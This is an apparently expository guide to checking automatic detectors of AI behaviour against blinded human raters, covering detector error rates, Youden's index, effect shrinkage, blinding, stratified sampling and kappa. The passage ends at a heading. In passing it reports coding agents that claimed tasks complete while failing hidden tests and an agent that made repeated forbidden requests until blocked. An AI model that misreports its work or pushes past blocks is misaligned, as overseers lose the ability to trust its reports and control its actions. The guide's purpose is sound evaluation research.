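# Checking automatic detectors of AI behaviour against blinded human raters

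## What a detector-based conclusion claims, and what could make it wrong

Many studies of AI behaviour compare how often a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does something under two or more settings, such as refusing a request, making a false claim or admitting that an attempt failed. Researchers often collect thousands of responses, so they usually use a program to label which ones show the behaviour. The main result is the difference between two settings in the percentage of responses given that label. This difference can be wrong even when the program labels most responses correctly. One remedy is to have human raters label some of the same responses without knowing which setting each came from.

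*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) uses a typical design. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompts. One follow-up neutrally asked the model to reconsider; another insisted that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. A program marked every response that made a specific unsupported claim about the invented thing, and Crayton compared the shares of responses marked.

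A *condition* is one of the settings the study compares, such as a prompt, a training method or a whole model. The *detector* is the automatic procedure that labels each response as showing the behaviour or not. The *base rate* is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and the *effect* is the difference in that rate between two conditions. The study's conclusion is a claim about an effect, inferred from the detector's yes-or-no labels on individual responses.

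### Kinds of detector and their usual errors

The simplest detectors search for word patterns. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles and counted admissions of failure by searching the models' reasoning for phrases such as "unable to find", "closest" and "falls short". Such a search takes very little computation, and anyone can check why it flagged a response. It usually errs by missing admissions, because models also admit failure in words that aren't on the list. On 97 examples with a human label, the detector agreed with the human on 80 and never flagged an admission that the human judged absent. The undercount can be large. For a bigger model with no prior training on the standard wording of a failure report, the phrase list put admissions at 6% to 63% of failures across eight training runs, while estimates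 calibrated by blind reading ranged from 17% to 100%.

Refusal detection shows the same pattern. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard list of 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", with two annotators' consensus labels for 200 responses from 32 models. The list was right 93% of the time when it flagged a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

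A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier named WildGuard matched the consensus of three annotators on 96.3% of responses, against 90.0% for phrase matching. WildGuard also labelled as refusals some responses on which the annotators disagreed because the model had complied only in part. The paper treats these cases as ambiguous rather than as classifier errors. That is fair for any single response, but a classifier that labels most ambiguous cases the same way still biases the refusal count.

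A language-model judge is a second model that receives the response together with written instructions and returns a label. It handles paraphrase better, but its mistakes are harder to predict. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defences for models that take audio input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless material on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger. Other judges miss more than they over-flag. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. A judge that agrees with humans on one label may still disagree on another. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) agreed almost perfectly with two reviewers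 on whether a model had helped, deflected or refused, but it marked "engagement" and "harm" consistently more often than they did.

Hybrids combine these methods, typically by using rules to classify the easy responses and sending the rest to a judge. Crayton's detector works this way. In a sample that Crayton deliberately loaded with difficult responses, the judge classified 48% of them and scored 0.545 on F1, a common accuracy score that ignores correctly unflagged responses, while the rules scored 0.762. Crayton points out that the judge received the harder responses, so its lower score does not show that it was the weak part. The gap does mean that a hybrid's overall accuracy depends on how many responses go to each method, which can change with the prompt.

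### Counting the errors

To measure any of this, researchers need a *reference label* to compare with the detector's output. This label normally comes from a human rater and may itself be wrong.

A small real case comes from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where a hybrid of keywords and a judge labelled 100 responses for abstention, meaning that the model declined to commit to an answer. The majority label of the human annotators was the reference. Setting the two labels side by side sorts the responses into four *confusion counts*:

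- 30 true positives, which both the detector and the annotators labelled as abstentions;
- 13 false positives, which only the detector did;
- 3 false negatives, which only the annotators did;
- 54 true negatives, which neither did.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 30 of 33, or 0.91. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 54 of 67, or 0.81. Both are estimates, since the annotators' majority stands in for the truth. *Youden's index*, or J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.72. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases at the same rate, and so carries no information about the behaviour.

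### How equal errors shrink an effect

A hypothetical study has 1,000 responses in each of two conditions, control and treated. The behaviour occurs in 10% of control responses and 30% of treated ones, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both conditions.

| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the behaviour | 100 | 300 |
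| True positives (90% of those) | 90 | 270 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| Responses without the behaviour | 900 | 700 |
| False positives (5% of those) | 45 | 35 |
| True negatives | 855 | 665 |
| Flagged in total | 135 (13.5%) | 305 (30.5%) |

The detector gives a rate of 13.5% in the control condition and 30.5% in the treatment condition, an effect of 17 points. Both rates are higher than the true rates, but the effect is smaller than the true effect. The control condition has more responses without the behaviour, so it has more false positives. It also has fewer true cases, so the detector misses fewer of them.

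The general rule takes two lines. If the true rate in a condition is p, then

detected rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and collecting the terms in p gives

detected rate = (1 − specificity) + J × p.

The constant (1 − specificity) is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The detected effect therefore equals J times the true effect, which here is 0.85 × 20 = 17. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for comparisons between models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) derives the same factor of 0.85, from the same sensitivity and specificity, for changes to a commercial product. Both derivations require the detector's error rates to be equal in the conditions compared. If the rates differ, the rule no longer holds, and the detected effect can even have the opposite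 sign to the true effect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates a single rate when it is low and understates it when it is high. The change happens at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, for the invented detector. A behaviour with a true rate of 60% would have a measured rate of 56%.

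When the errors are equal, they distort an effect only mildly. Its direction survives as long as J is above zero, and where there is no true effect, the detector will not create one except by chance. Collecting more responses does not correct the shrinkage, because it only makes the estimate of 17 more precise. The shrinkage also reduces statistical power. By the usual variance formula for a difference between two proportions, this detector needs about one and a half times as many responses as a perfect one to separate the effect from chance equally well. A study that reports how many times more common the behaviour became has a different distortion, because the constant does not cancel in a division. In this example, the detected rate rose by a factor of about 2.3 when the true rate tripled.

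Accuracy is a poor guide to these problems. The invented detector labels 94% of the 2,000 responses correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 80% of them and would show no effect. Collot and colleagues report two real judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The judge with the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) had the lower J (0.49 against 0.61). If its error rates were the same in both groups being compared, the difference it measured would be only about half the true difference.

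### Three questions that validation reports run together

When a paper reports that its detector "agrees with humans", it may be using that figure as evidence for any of three claims: that the detector labels single responses correctly, that it measures the difference between conditions correctly, or that the label means what the study says it means.

Most published validation concerns single responses, and even there high agreement can hide errors that consistently go in one direction. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on 95 of 100 language-model reviews of flawed claims. In all five disagreements, the human credited the model with finding the flaw and the judge did not, so the rate of finding flaws was 44% by the human's labels and 39% by the judge's. The paper therefore treats its published rates as lower bounds, while *SARSteer*, whose judge erred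 in the other direction, treats its own as upper bounds. This is reasonable for a single rate but not for an effect, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not bound the difference, and in the invented study both rates are overstated while the effect is understated.

A detector's estimate of a difference needs its own evidence. Schultzberg makes this point about companies that use automatic scores to decide on product changes. Those decisions depend on the effects of the changes, while agreement between the judge and humans on individual outputs is evidence about the outputs. A detector can also get the difference right while misjudging individual outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes comparisons of two models on law and engineering questions in which an uncorrected estimate was close to the true gap only because the judge's errors on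 the two models happened to cancel.

The question of meaning is about the *construct*, the behaviour a study claims to measure, as distinct from the rule used to label that behaviour. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave twelve models hints towards wrong answers, kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and measured how often its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate was 74.4% using a set of 38 word patterns, 82.6% using the same patterns backed by a panel of three judges, and 69.7% using a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The models' ranking also depended on the method, with one model placing first of twelve under the patterns-plus-panel method and seventh under the separate judge.

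Young attributes much of the disagreement to the use of one name for two different constructs. Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested answer B, works through the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement because the hint appears in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 had to determine whether the hint was a *reason* for the answer, and rejected this case. Both readings are defensible. Young had no human labels, and they alone would not have settled the disagreement, because someone must first tell the raters which construct to look for. Experimental conditions can also conflate two different things. One of Crayton's prompts told the model to assume that the invented thing existed, which permits a hypothetical answer, so relabelling the responses cannot turn a comparison with that prompt into a test of social pressure.

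### What a blinded human check adds

Most of these faults don't show in the detector's own output. A perfect detector would also report 13.5% and 30.5% if those were the true rates. Finding the missing three points requires a second, independent measurement, which human raters provide by labelling responses from both conditions. Their labels give separate confusion counts for each condition and an effect to compare with the detector's effect on the same responses. These reference labels can also be wrong, and raters who share an assumption with the detector will make the same mistakes.

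The human ratings are a useful check only if they are not biased towards the hypothesis. Borderline responses are common, and a rater who knows that a response comes from the treated condition, and expects the treatment to work, may be inclined to count it as showing the behaviour. Suppose that such a rater wrongly accepts 5% of the treated responses that lack the behaviour and makes no other mistake. That adds 35 cases, which raises the treated rate to 33.5% and the human-rated effect to 23.5 points. The detector would then appear to understate the effect by 6.5 points when it actually understates it by 3, and the human check would exaggerate the study's result. Hiding the condition from the raters prevents this bias. Hiding the detector's label also matters, because a rater who can see it may simply go along with it. The annotators in *SARSteer* did not see the model's identity, the condition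 or the judge's label.

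## Designing the blinded human check

### What the raters should not know

Researchers can hide four facts from a rater: the condition, the detector's label, the hypothesis and the identity of the model. Researchers who call their raters "blind" should say which of these facts they hid, because knowing each one causes a different bias.

Knowing the condition does the most harm, since it can shift the labels in one condition only.

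Showing raters the detector's labels makes the detector look better than it is. In the hypothetical study with a true effect of 20 points and a detected effect of 17, if the raters see the labels and go along with half of the detector's mistakes, they report rates of 11.75% and 30.25%. That is an effect of 18.5 points, so the detector seems to fall short by 1.5 points instead of 3. In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) studied whether a model keeps obeying an instruction after the user withdraws it, using a program to check the model's code for the withdrawn behaviour. Zhu kept the program's results out of every file that the raters received. A language-model judge needs similar blinding. In *Confidently Deceptive*, a study of how a model's stated confidence relates to deception, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) deleted the confidence statements before a judge looked for deception.

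Raters who don't know the hypothesis can't skew their ratings to support it, even if they guess the condition correctly. Authors who rate their own data lack this protection because they know the hypothesis. One of Zhu's two raters was an author, so Zhu recruited the other from outside the project, and the two did not discuss their judgments while rating.

The model's identity is worth hiding because raters have expectations about well-known systems and may judge one of them more leniently. In a study that compares models, the identity is the condition that blinding is meant to hide. In other studies, a rater who recognises the model may also work out which setting produced the response.

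Interim results can unblind a rater too. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a one-page file of rules changes what coding agents do (a coding agent is a language model that edits and runs software by itself). Each agent worked with no file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri was the only rater, and postponed the statistics until after the first round of rating to avoid seeing results by condition. The postponed statistics included an early analysis meant to decide whether to add another condition, in which the agent would see the rules again at every step. Because of the delay, the experiment was already over when the analysis showed that this condition should be added for two of the agents. A colleague who did no rating could have run the early analysis without unblinding the rater.

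### The medical evidence on unblinded assessors

Medical researchers have measured how far unblinded assessors distort a result, and their two main approaches give different answers.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. For each trial, they divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio, which measures how much the treatment changed the odds of the outcome, by the blinded assessors' odds ratio. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors saw more benefit. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. A companion review in 2013 found that the effect was exaggerated by 68% for outcomes measured on a scale.

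The 2012 review also found that blinded and unblinded assessors usually agreed. The bias came from a small number of patients whom the unblinded assessors classified differently, mostly in the treatment's favour. As with detectors, high agreement on individual cases gives little assurance that the estimated effect is unbiased.

The later study, MetaBLIND, found much weaker evidence of bias. In *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials*, Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared trials with and without blinding, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes judged by observers, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. They found no evidence of an average difference. They thought that blinding might matter less than people believe, or that their method was too imprecise or too open to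 confounding to detect a difference. They advised researchers to continue blinding.

The earlier design is more direct, because the assessors judged the same outcome in the same trial. Its weakness is selection, since investigators may use two sets of assessors because they already suspect bias. The individual trials also varied enormously, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4. MetaBLIND covers far more trials, but an unblinded trial can differ from a blinded one in many other ways. The two results are closer than their conclusions suggest, since MetaBLIND's interval includes an exaggeration of up to 31%. Neither figure applies directly to people who label AI responses, but many of those labels are subjective. Blinding a surgeon or a patient may be impossible, whereas hiding a column in a file takes almost no effort, so even a modest chance of bias justifies it.

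### The rating file, and responses that reveal their condition

The file that the raters open must itself be blinded. Dhuri exported the material to tables that showed a random key in place of the agent, the condition and the repository (the software project the agent worked on), and did not open the key during the first round of rating. One table held 31 warnings from automatic checkers about the agents' code, and another held 687 of the agents' final messages.

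Blinding can prevent raters from favouring the predicted result. The checkers raised 11 warnings in the condition with no file and 6 in the one with the rules file, a difference in the direction Dhuri had predicted. When read blind, all 31 warnings turned out to be false alarms. A rater who knew the conditions would have had a motive to find a few real bugs among the 11.

Researchers should shuffle the conditions together as well as hide the labels, because the order of the rows can give the labels away. Zhu gave each rater a rating program with the rules and worked examples built in, which also removes the need for messages between rater and researcher that could compromise the blinding.

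Some responses show raters which condition they came from. In Dhuri's study, 21 of the 687 messages named the rules file, and Dhuri marked them as not blind. These were only 3% of the messages, but 17 of the 21 came from the rules-file condition, 4 from the neutral-file condition and none from the condition with no file.

The marking also missed some messages that pointed to the rules file. Dhuri's most striking result concerned 11 steps in which an agent reported its task complete while failing more than half of a set of hidden tests. All 11 came from Codex CLI working with the rules file. Three of the messages explained a choice as following "repository rules" or "repository instructions". They didn't name the file, so they were not among the 21, and Dhuri concedes that they were "blind in name only". Others mentioned a technical requirement from the rules file, which the file's author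 would almost certainly recognise. This did limited damage, because the hidden tests supplied half of the label automatically and Dhuri only had to judge whether the message claimed completion. With a more subjective label, the same leak could have produced the result.

A researcher has three options for such responses. Dropping them is the worst, because it removes more responses from one condition than from another, and the dropped responses may differ from the rest. Editing out the revealing words works when the label doesn't depend on them, but it would fail in a study like Young's, which measured whether the model mentioned a hint. The third option is to keep the responses, mark them before anyone rates them, and report the effect with and without them. Someone who knows the conditions but does no rating should mark them, looking for the condition's name and any other clue to it.

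Researchers can also test the blinding by asking raters to guess the condition of each response. Raters can beat the 50% expected from coin tosses without any leak, because the behaviour itself is a clue to the condition. In the hypothetical study, where the true rates are 10% and 30%, a rater who guesses "treated" whenever the behaviour appears and "control" otherwise is right 60% of the time. For a fairer test, researchers can check whether the guesses are associated with the condition among responses the rater labelled as showing the behaviour, and separately among the rest.

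Raters who have seen the key can no longer rate blind. Dhuri opened it after the first round, then found that the rating form had skipped many responses, and had to do two more rounds already knowing the results. In one of them, Dhuri confirmed 68 of 70 new candidates. A blind rater might have done the same, but we can't tell from Dhuri's labels. It is safer for a colleague to hold the key until the researchers have checked that the labels are complete.

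### Choosing which responses to rate

The simplest plan is to draw a random sample of the same size from each condition. This needs no weighting to give unbiased estimates of the human-rated effect and of the detector's sensitivity and specificity in each condition. However, if the behaviour is rare, the sample will contain few examples of it. In the hypothetical study, about 10 of 100 control responses show the behaviour, and the detector misses about one of those. An estimate of sensitivity based on 10 cases is too imprecise to be much use.

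Random samples also have to be larger than researchers might expect. With 100 responses per condition, the standard error of the human-rated effect is 5.5 points. The difference between the detector-measured and human-rated effects has a smaller standard error, 3.4 points, because both effects come from the same responses. That is still larger than the 3-point shortfall the check is meant to detect. Reducing it to 1.5 points takes about 530 responses per condition.

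Stratifying by the detector's label makes better use of the raters' time. The researcher draws separate random samples from the flagged and the unflagged responses in each condition, and records the probability with which each response could enter the sample. Each rated response then stands for a known number of others. For the control condition, the result might look like this:

| Control condition | Flagged | Unflagged |
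|---|---|---|
| All responses | 135 | 865 |
| Responses rated | 100 | 100 |
| Rated as showing the behaviour | 67 | 1 |
| Responses that each rated one stands for | 1.35 | 8.65 |
| Estimated responses with the behaviour | 90 | 9 |

The estimated sensitivity is 90 out of 99, or 91%, close to the true 90%. Without the weights, it would be 67 out of 68, or 99%, and the specificity would be 75% instead of 95%. The unweighted figures are poor estimates of the detector's performance because the sample heavily over-represents flagged responses. With 200 ratings per condition, half of them flagged, the standard error of the detector-human difference is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for a simple random sample of the same size.

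The estimate depends heavily on how many missed cases the raters find, because the weights make one missed case in the table count for almost nine. If the raters had found none, which would happen in about three samples out of ten, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and if they had found three, it would be 78%.

Zhu's audit has this form. From 1,206 pieces of code, Zhu drew 182: all 82 that the detector flagged for the withdrawn behaviour, 60 that it classed as merely mentioning the behaviour, and 40 in which it found no trace. The raters' labels gave a precision (the share of flagged responses that really show the behaviour) of 0.951. This figure is firm because the raters read every flagged case. They found no missed cases among the other 100, and Zhu properly reports a sensitivity of 1.000 only "within the audited sample". The detector left 1,124 pieces of code unflagged. Even if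 the 100 were a simple random draw from these and the raters could judge every one, finding no misses would be consistent with missed cases making up as much as 3% of the unflagged code, or about 34 pieces. Sensitivity would then be only about 70%.

A sample of hard cases like Crayton's shows which kinds of wording the detector gets wrong and where the rating guide is unclear. Researchers can't use it to estimate the detector's error rates in the study, because nobody knows how many responses each hard case represents. They can't use it to estimate the effect either, unless the conditions happen to produce hard cases equally often. Researchers who want both can draw a random or stratified sample for the estimates, keep the hard cases in a separate file, and report those results separately.

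Auditing only the flagged responses takes less reading and finds false positives, as with Dhuri's 31 warnings, but it gives no information about the cases the detector missed.

Dhuri's first round shows how large the gap can be. The sample included many unflagged messages, but the form contained a question for the rater only where the detector, a set of word patterns, had raised a flag. In 45 runs the agents had access to a destructive action, and the detector flagged 7 messages as asking a person for confirmation first. Dhuri confirmed all 7, a precision of 100%. A later search with broader patterns found 22 more, and Dhuri eventually confirmed 21 of them. The detector had missed them because its patterns did not cover the phrase "decision needed from a person". Its sensitivity was therefore at most 7 out of 28, or 25%, and may have been lower, because Dhuri never read the other 16 messages,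 which matched neither set of patterns. Reading a random sample of those 16 would have checked wording that the patterns did not cover.

Counting the missed cases also reversed a comparison. By the first-round labels, agents asked for confirmation in 2 of 15 runs with no file and 4 of 15 with the neutral file. By the final labels, the counts were 11 and 9. Differences of two runs in 15 could easily be chance, and Dhuri drew no formal conclusion from them. But a human had confirmed every positive label in the first round, so a reader could have mistaken the comparison for a human-checked result.

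Precision also has the drawback of depending on the base rate. In the hypothetical study, it is 67% in the control condition (90 of 135) and 89% in the treated condition (270 of 305), although the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Someone who audited only flagged responses might wrongly conclude that the detector works worse on control responses.

Every condition needs its own human-rated sample, with rare exceptions. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that often repeats a falsehood when a question assumes it. They altered the model's internal activations in several ways and counted how many of 25 replies then gave the correct answer. Two blinded annotators rated all 25 replies for the main method, which corrected 11. For a comparison method, only 3 of the 25 replies changed, so they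 left these unrated. That was reasonable because the comparison method could have corrected at most three replies, still well below 11.

### The rating guide and the raters

The rating guide turns the construct into a rule that raters can apply to a piece of text. A one-sentence definition is rarely enough, and most of the work of writing the guide is deciding in advance how to rate borderline cases.

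Dhuri's data contain several borderline cases. One agent made seven forbidden requests, all of which were blocked, and then reported that the action required confirmation. Dhuri first counted this as seeking confirmation but later reversed the decision because the agent had not asked before acting. Another agent avoided a suspicious software package only because it wasn't available, which Dhuri did not count as recognising the danger. A guide should settle such questions before rating starts, because a rater who settles them along the way may do so inconsistently.

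In a separate check by Zhu, the program and a human rater agreed on all of 713 code samples. They disagreed only among another 49, where the code looked correct but the program couldn't parse the broken formatting around it. The program counted these as failures to follow the instruction, while the rater often counted them as successes. Either rule is defensible, but if researchers don't specify which one to use, they will report disagreements about formatting as detector error.

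At least two people should rate the responses independently. With only one rater, that person's mistakes and habits can't be told apart from facts about the responses. Dhuri looked for a second rater but found none, so could not report an agreement figure. Publishing both rating tables in full, as Dhuri did, at least lets someone else repeat the work.

Davide and Collovà needed human raters because their automatic check searched for the right answer as a string of characters, so it could not recognise a paraphrase or a negation. Their two annotators gave the same yes-or-no label to 84% of the 25 replies (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.68). They disagreed on the other four, so the count of corrected replies could change by as many as four depending on how these are resolved. The result holds however they are resolved, because removing a random direction from the activations corrected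 no replies, and even 7 corrections against 0 would give a p-value of 0.016 on the paper's test.

Researchers should report agreement as it stood before the raters discussed or resolved any differences. Zhu's two raters agreed on 91.8% of the 182 pieces of code. Zhu then resolved the 15 disagreements with a mechanical rule, fixed in advance, based on whether the code defined the withdrawn function. The same kind of evidence showed that, in four cases, the rater had wrongly contradicted the detector. The model had defined the function just below a comment saying it had been removed, and the comment misled the rater. Correcting these mistakes raised the detector's precision from 0.951 to 1.000.

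The correction is probably right, but the new figure is weaker evidence than the old one. The mechanical rule and the detector both look for the function's definition, so they were bound to agree. Zhu acknowledges this and treats the blind ratings as the primary result. Zhu also kept the original labels alongside the resolved ones, so readers can calculate both figures.

The form should include a "cannot judge" option. Without one, raters give doubtful cases whichever label feels like the default, and the data don't record their doubt. Zhu's raters used the option on 30% and 22% of the 182 pieces of code, and all 15 of their disagreements involved it.

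Cases that raters can't judge complicate the analysis, because they may be more common in one condition. Suppose raters read 100 responses from each condition. In the control condition they find the behaviour in 9 and can't judge 5. In the treated condition they find it in 26 and can't judge 12. Leaving out the doubtful cases gives rates of 9.5% and 29.5%, an effect of 20 points. If all the doubtful control responses showed the behaviour and none of the treated ones did, the effect would be 12 points, and in the opposite case it would be 29. Readers can see how much the result depends on the doubtful cases if the report gives this range and the number of doubtful cases in each condition.

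### Testing the raters on known answers

A blinded, well-sampled check can still fail if the raters cannot detect the behaviour. Researchers can test for this by giving them items with known answers, preferably before the raters see the main file.

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) altered the internal activations of three language models to make their replies more empathetic. In one model, Qwen, an automatic classifier's score for emotional warmth rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about a quarter of the natural gap between replies to emotional and to neutral prompts. Jisun then recruited six unpaid volunteers, who knew neither the conditions nor the hypotheses, to see whether people would notice the change.

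The volunteers compared replies in pairs. Eight pairs contained an altered and an unaltered reply from Qwen. Another 16 were test pairs that Jisun had written so that one reply was clearly warmer, or clearly showed more understanding, than the other. On warmth, the volunteers chose the intended reply in 23 of the 42 trials in which they committed to an answer. On understanding, they did so in 21 of 47. Both results are about what would be expected by chance. Two of the six volunteers passed the warmth test, and none passed the understanding test.

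On the real pairs, the volunteers preferred the altered reply 13 times and the unaltered reply 16 times, and called the two the same 19 times. Jisun correctly reported the human effect as unmeasurable, not as zero. A rater who picks the correct reply with probability q shrinks any true preference by a factor of 2q − 1, which plays the same part here as Youden's index does for a detector. The volunteers were right 23 times out of 42 on the test pairs, so the factor is about 0.1. Even if every altered reply had been warmer, they would have chosen it only about 55% of the time, and a handful of pairs is too few to reveal so small a preference. Without the test pairs, the results would have looked like evidence that people do not perceive the change and that the classifier's score had risen for some irrelevant reason.

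One person wrote the test pairs according to one understanding of warmth, and other readers may reasonably have disagreed with it, so the failure does not show that the volunteers were careless. The automatic classifier had similar trouble when Jisun tested it on 16 other pairs whose two texts differed only in how much understanding they showed. It ranked 11 of the pairs as intended, too few to distinguish from chance. The test assesses the raters, the guide and the items together, and a failure in any of them makes a null result impossible to interpret. Jisun suggests using a larger or trained panel next.

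Passing matters most when the raters find no difference. If they find one, they have shown that they can perceive something, but it may be a clue to the condition, which is another reason for blinding.

Eight test items per behaviour are too few to qualify an individual rater. A pass mark of 7 is reasonable for keeping out guessers, who would reach it only 3.5% of the time, but a good rater who is right 80% of the time would fail half the time. With 20 items and a pass mark of 15, a guesser passes 2% of the time and the same good rater passes 80% of the time. The researchers should fix the pass mark in advance and include items with and without the behaviour, so that a rater can't pass by giving the same answer throughout. The items should also be about as difficult as the real responses, since raters who can tell a warm reply from a rude one may still miss the smaller difference the study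 measures. The researchers can mix a few more items with known answers into the main file, unmarked, to check whether the raters' accuracy falls as they tire.

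## What agreement statistics show

Researchers usually use one number to summarise how well a detector's labels match human labels for the same responses. The simplest is *percent agreement*, the share of responses that the detector and the human rater labelled the same way. Like accuracy, it is almost automatically high when the behaviour is rare.

*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes the agreement expected by chance:

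kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own share of positive labels but assigned them without looking at the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

The 100 abstention labels from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* comprised 30 true positives, 13 false positives, 3 false negatives and 54 true negatives, so observed agreement was 84%. The detector flagged 43 responses and the annotators flagged 33. By chance, both would flag 0.43 × 0.33, or 14.2%, of responses, and neither would flag 0.57 × 0.67, or 38.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 52.4%, and kappa is (0.840 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524), or 0.66.

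The gap between the two statistics can be much larger than that. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 language-model judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this gap, because 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 if each answer in a pair wins half the time. The two statistics are comparable only when they cover the same items, and here the percentage leaves out comparisons that the humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. This difference probably explains the rest of the gap.

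### One detector, many kappas

Kappa depends on the base rate as well as the detector. The first three columns below describe the detector from the hypothetical study, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The last describes a detector that never flags anything. The bottom two rows show alternatives to kappa, which are explained later.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 1%, never flags |
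|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Chance agreement | 50.0% | 79.2% | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.5 |

At a base rate of 1%, the detector and the human raters would agree on more than 93% of cases by chance. The detector's errors hold its actual agreement to 95%, less than 2 percentage points above chance. About 85% of its flags are false positives.

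If this detector's error rates are the same in both conditions, it still measures 85% of the true difference between them, despite its low kappa of 0.25. This holds at any base rate, but false positives reduce statistical power more when the base rate is this low. To distinguish a rise from 1% to 2% from chance, the detector needs about five and a half times as many responses as a perfect one.

Comparing kappa between conditions is misleading for the same reason. In the hypothetical study, kappa is 0.74 in the control condition and 0.85 in the treated condition, although the detector works equally well in both.

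### Two kappas near zero

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked language models to write code for predicting outcomes such as a child's risk of harm. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled whether each model's explanation accurately described its code. On 105 responses from newer models, the judge called every explanation accurate, while one author found three inaccurate. They agreed on 102 responses, but kappa was 0.000 because a rater who always gives the same label agrees with any other rater exactly as often as chance predicts.

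The judge caught none of the three inaccuracies, which is clear from the zero but not from the 97% agreement. But three cases are very few, and a judge that catches half of all inaccuracies would still miss all three one time in eight. On a separate set of 45 deliberately difficult responses, the same judge had a kappa of 0.65 on the same question, so it can recognise some inaccurate explanations.

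The other case had plenty of data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, studied forum exchanges between language models. They used word lists to detect turns that challenged the previous turn, repaired a misunderstanding, or hedged. They also had a language-model judge label 10,000 turns from each of three collections. For challenges and repairs, the word lists and the judge agreed on more than 87% of turns, yet kappa was between 0.009 and 0.045.

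The raters can agree on most turns and still have a kappa near zero because both flag few turns. The word lists flagged 3% to 13% of turns and the judge only 0.3% to 3.6%. If a word list flagged 10% of turns and the judge 2%, they would agree on 88.4% by chance, and a kappa of 0.03 would mean that they actually agreed on 88.7%. The word list would then flag about 19% of the turns that the judge flags as challenges and 10% of the rest. If the judge's labels were correct, Youden's index for the word list would be about 0.09, and a true effect of 10 percentage points would appear as less than one point.

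Zhang, Wang and colleagues correctly point out that a uniform bias cancels when the same detector labels both sides of a comparison, but a detector can still shrink an effect to almost nothing. They sensibly based their main claim on hedging, where kappa was 0.70 in one collection, though only 0.38 in the collection that supplied the main result. No human had labelled the turns, so the low values for challenges and repairs don't show which labels were wrong. The errors may well come from the word list, because its cues for a challenge include "but" and "however", which appear in many sentences that don't challenge anything.

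A low kappa on lopsided labels can reflect real disagreement, though authors often dismiss it as an artefact. Zhang and Coston's judge also labelled whether a response acknowledged a particular statistical problem, and agreed with the author on 95 of 105 responses, with a kappa of 0.53. These figures imply that the two agreed the acknowledgement was missing in only 7 responses and disagreed about 10, so a count of missing acknowledgements would depend heavily on who labelled the responses.

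Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same single label, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models, but that value can only be a convention.

### What the alternatives repair and hide

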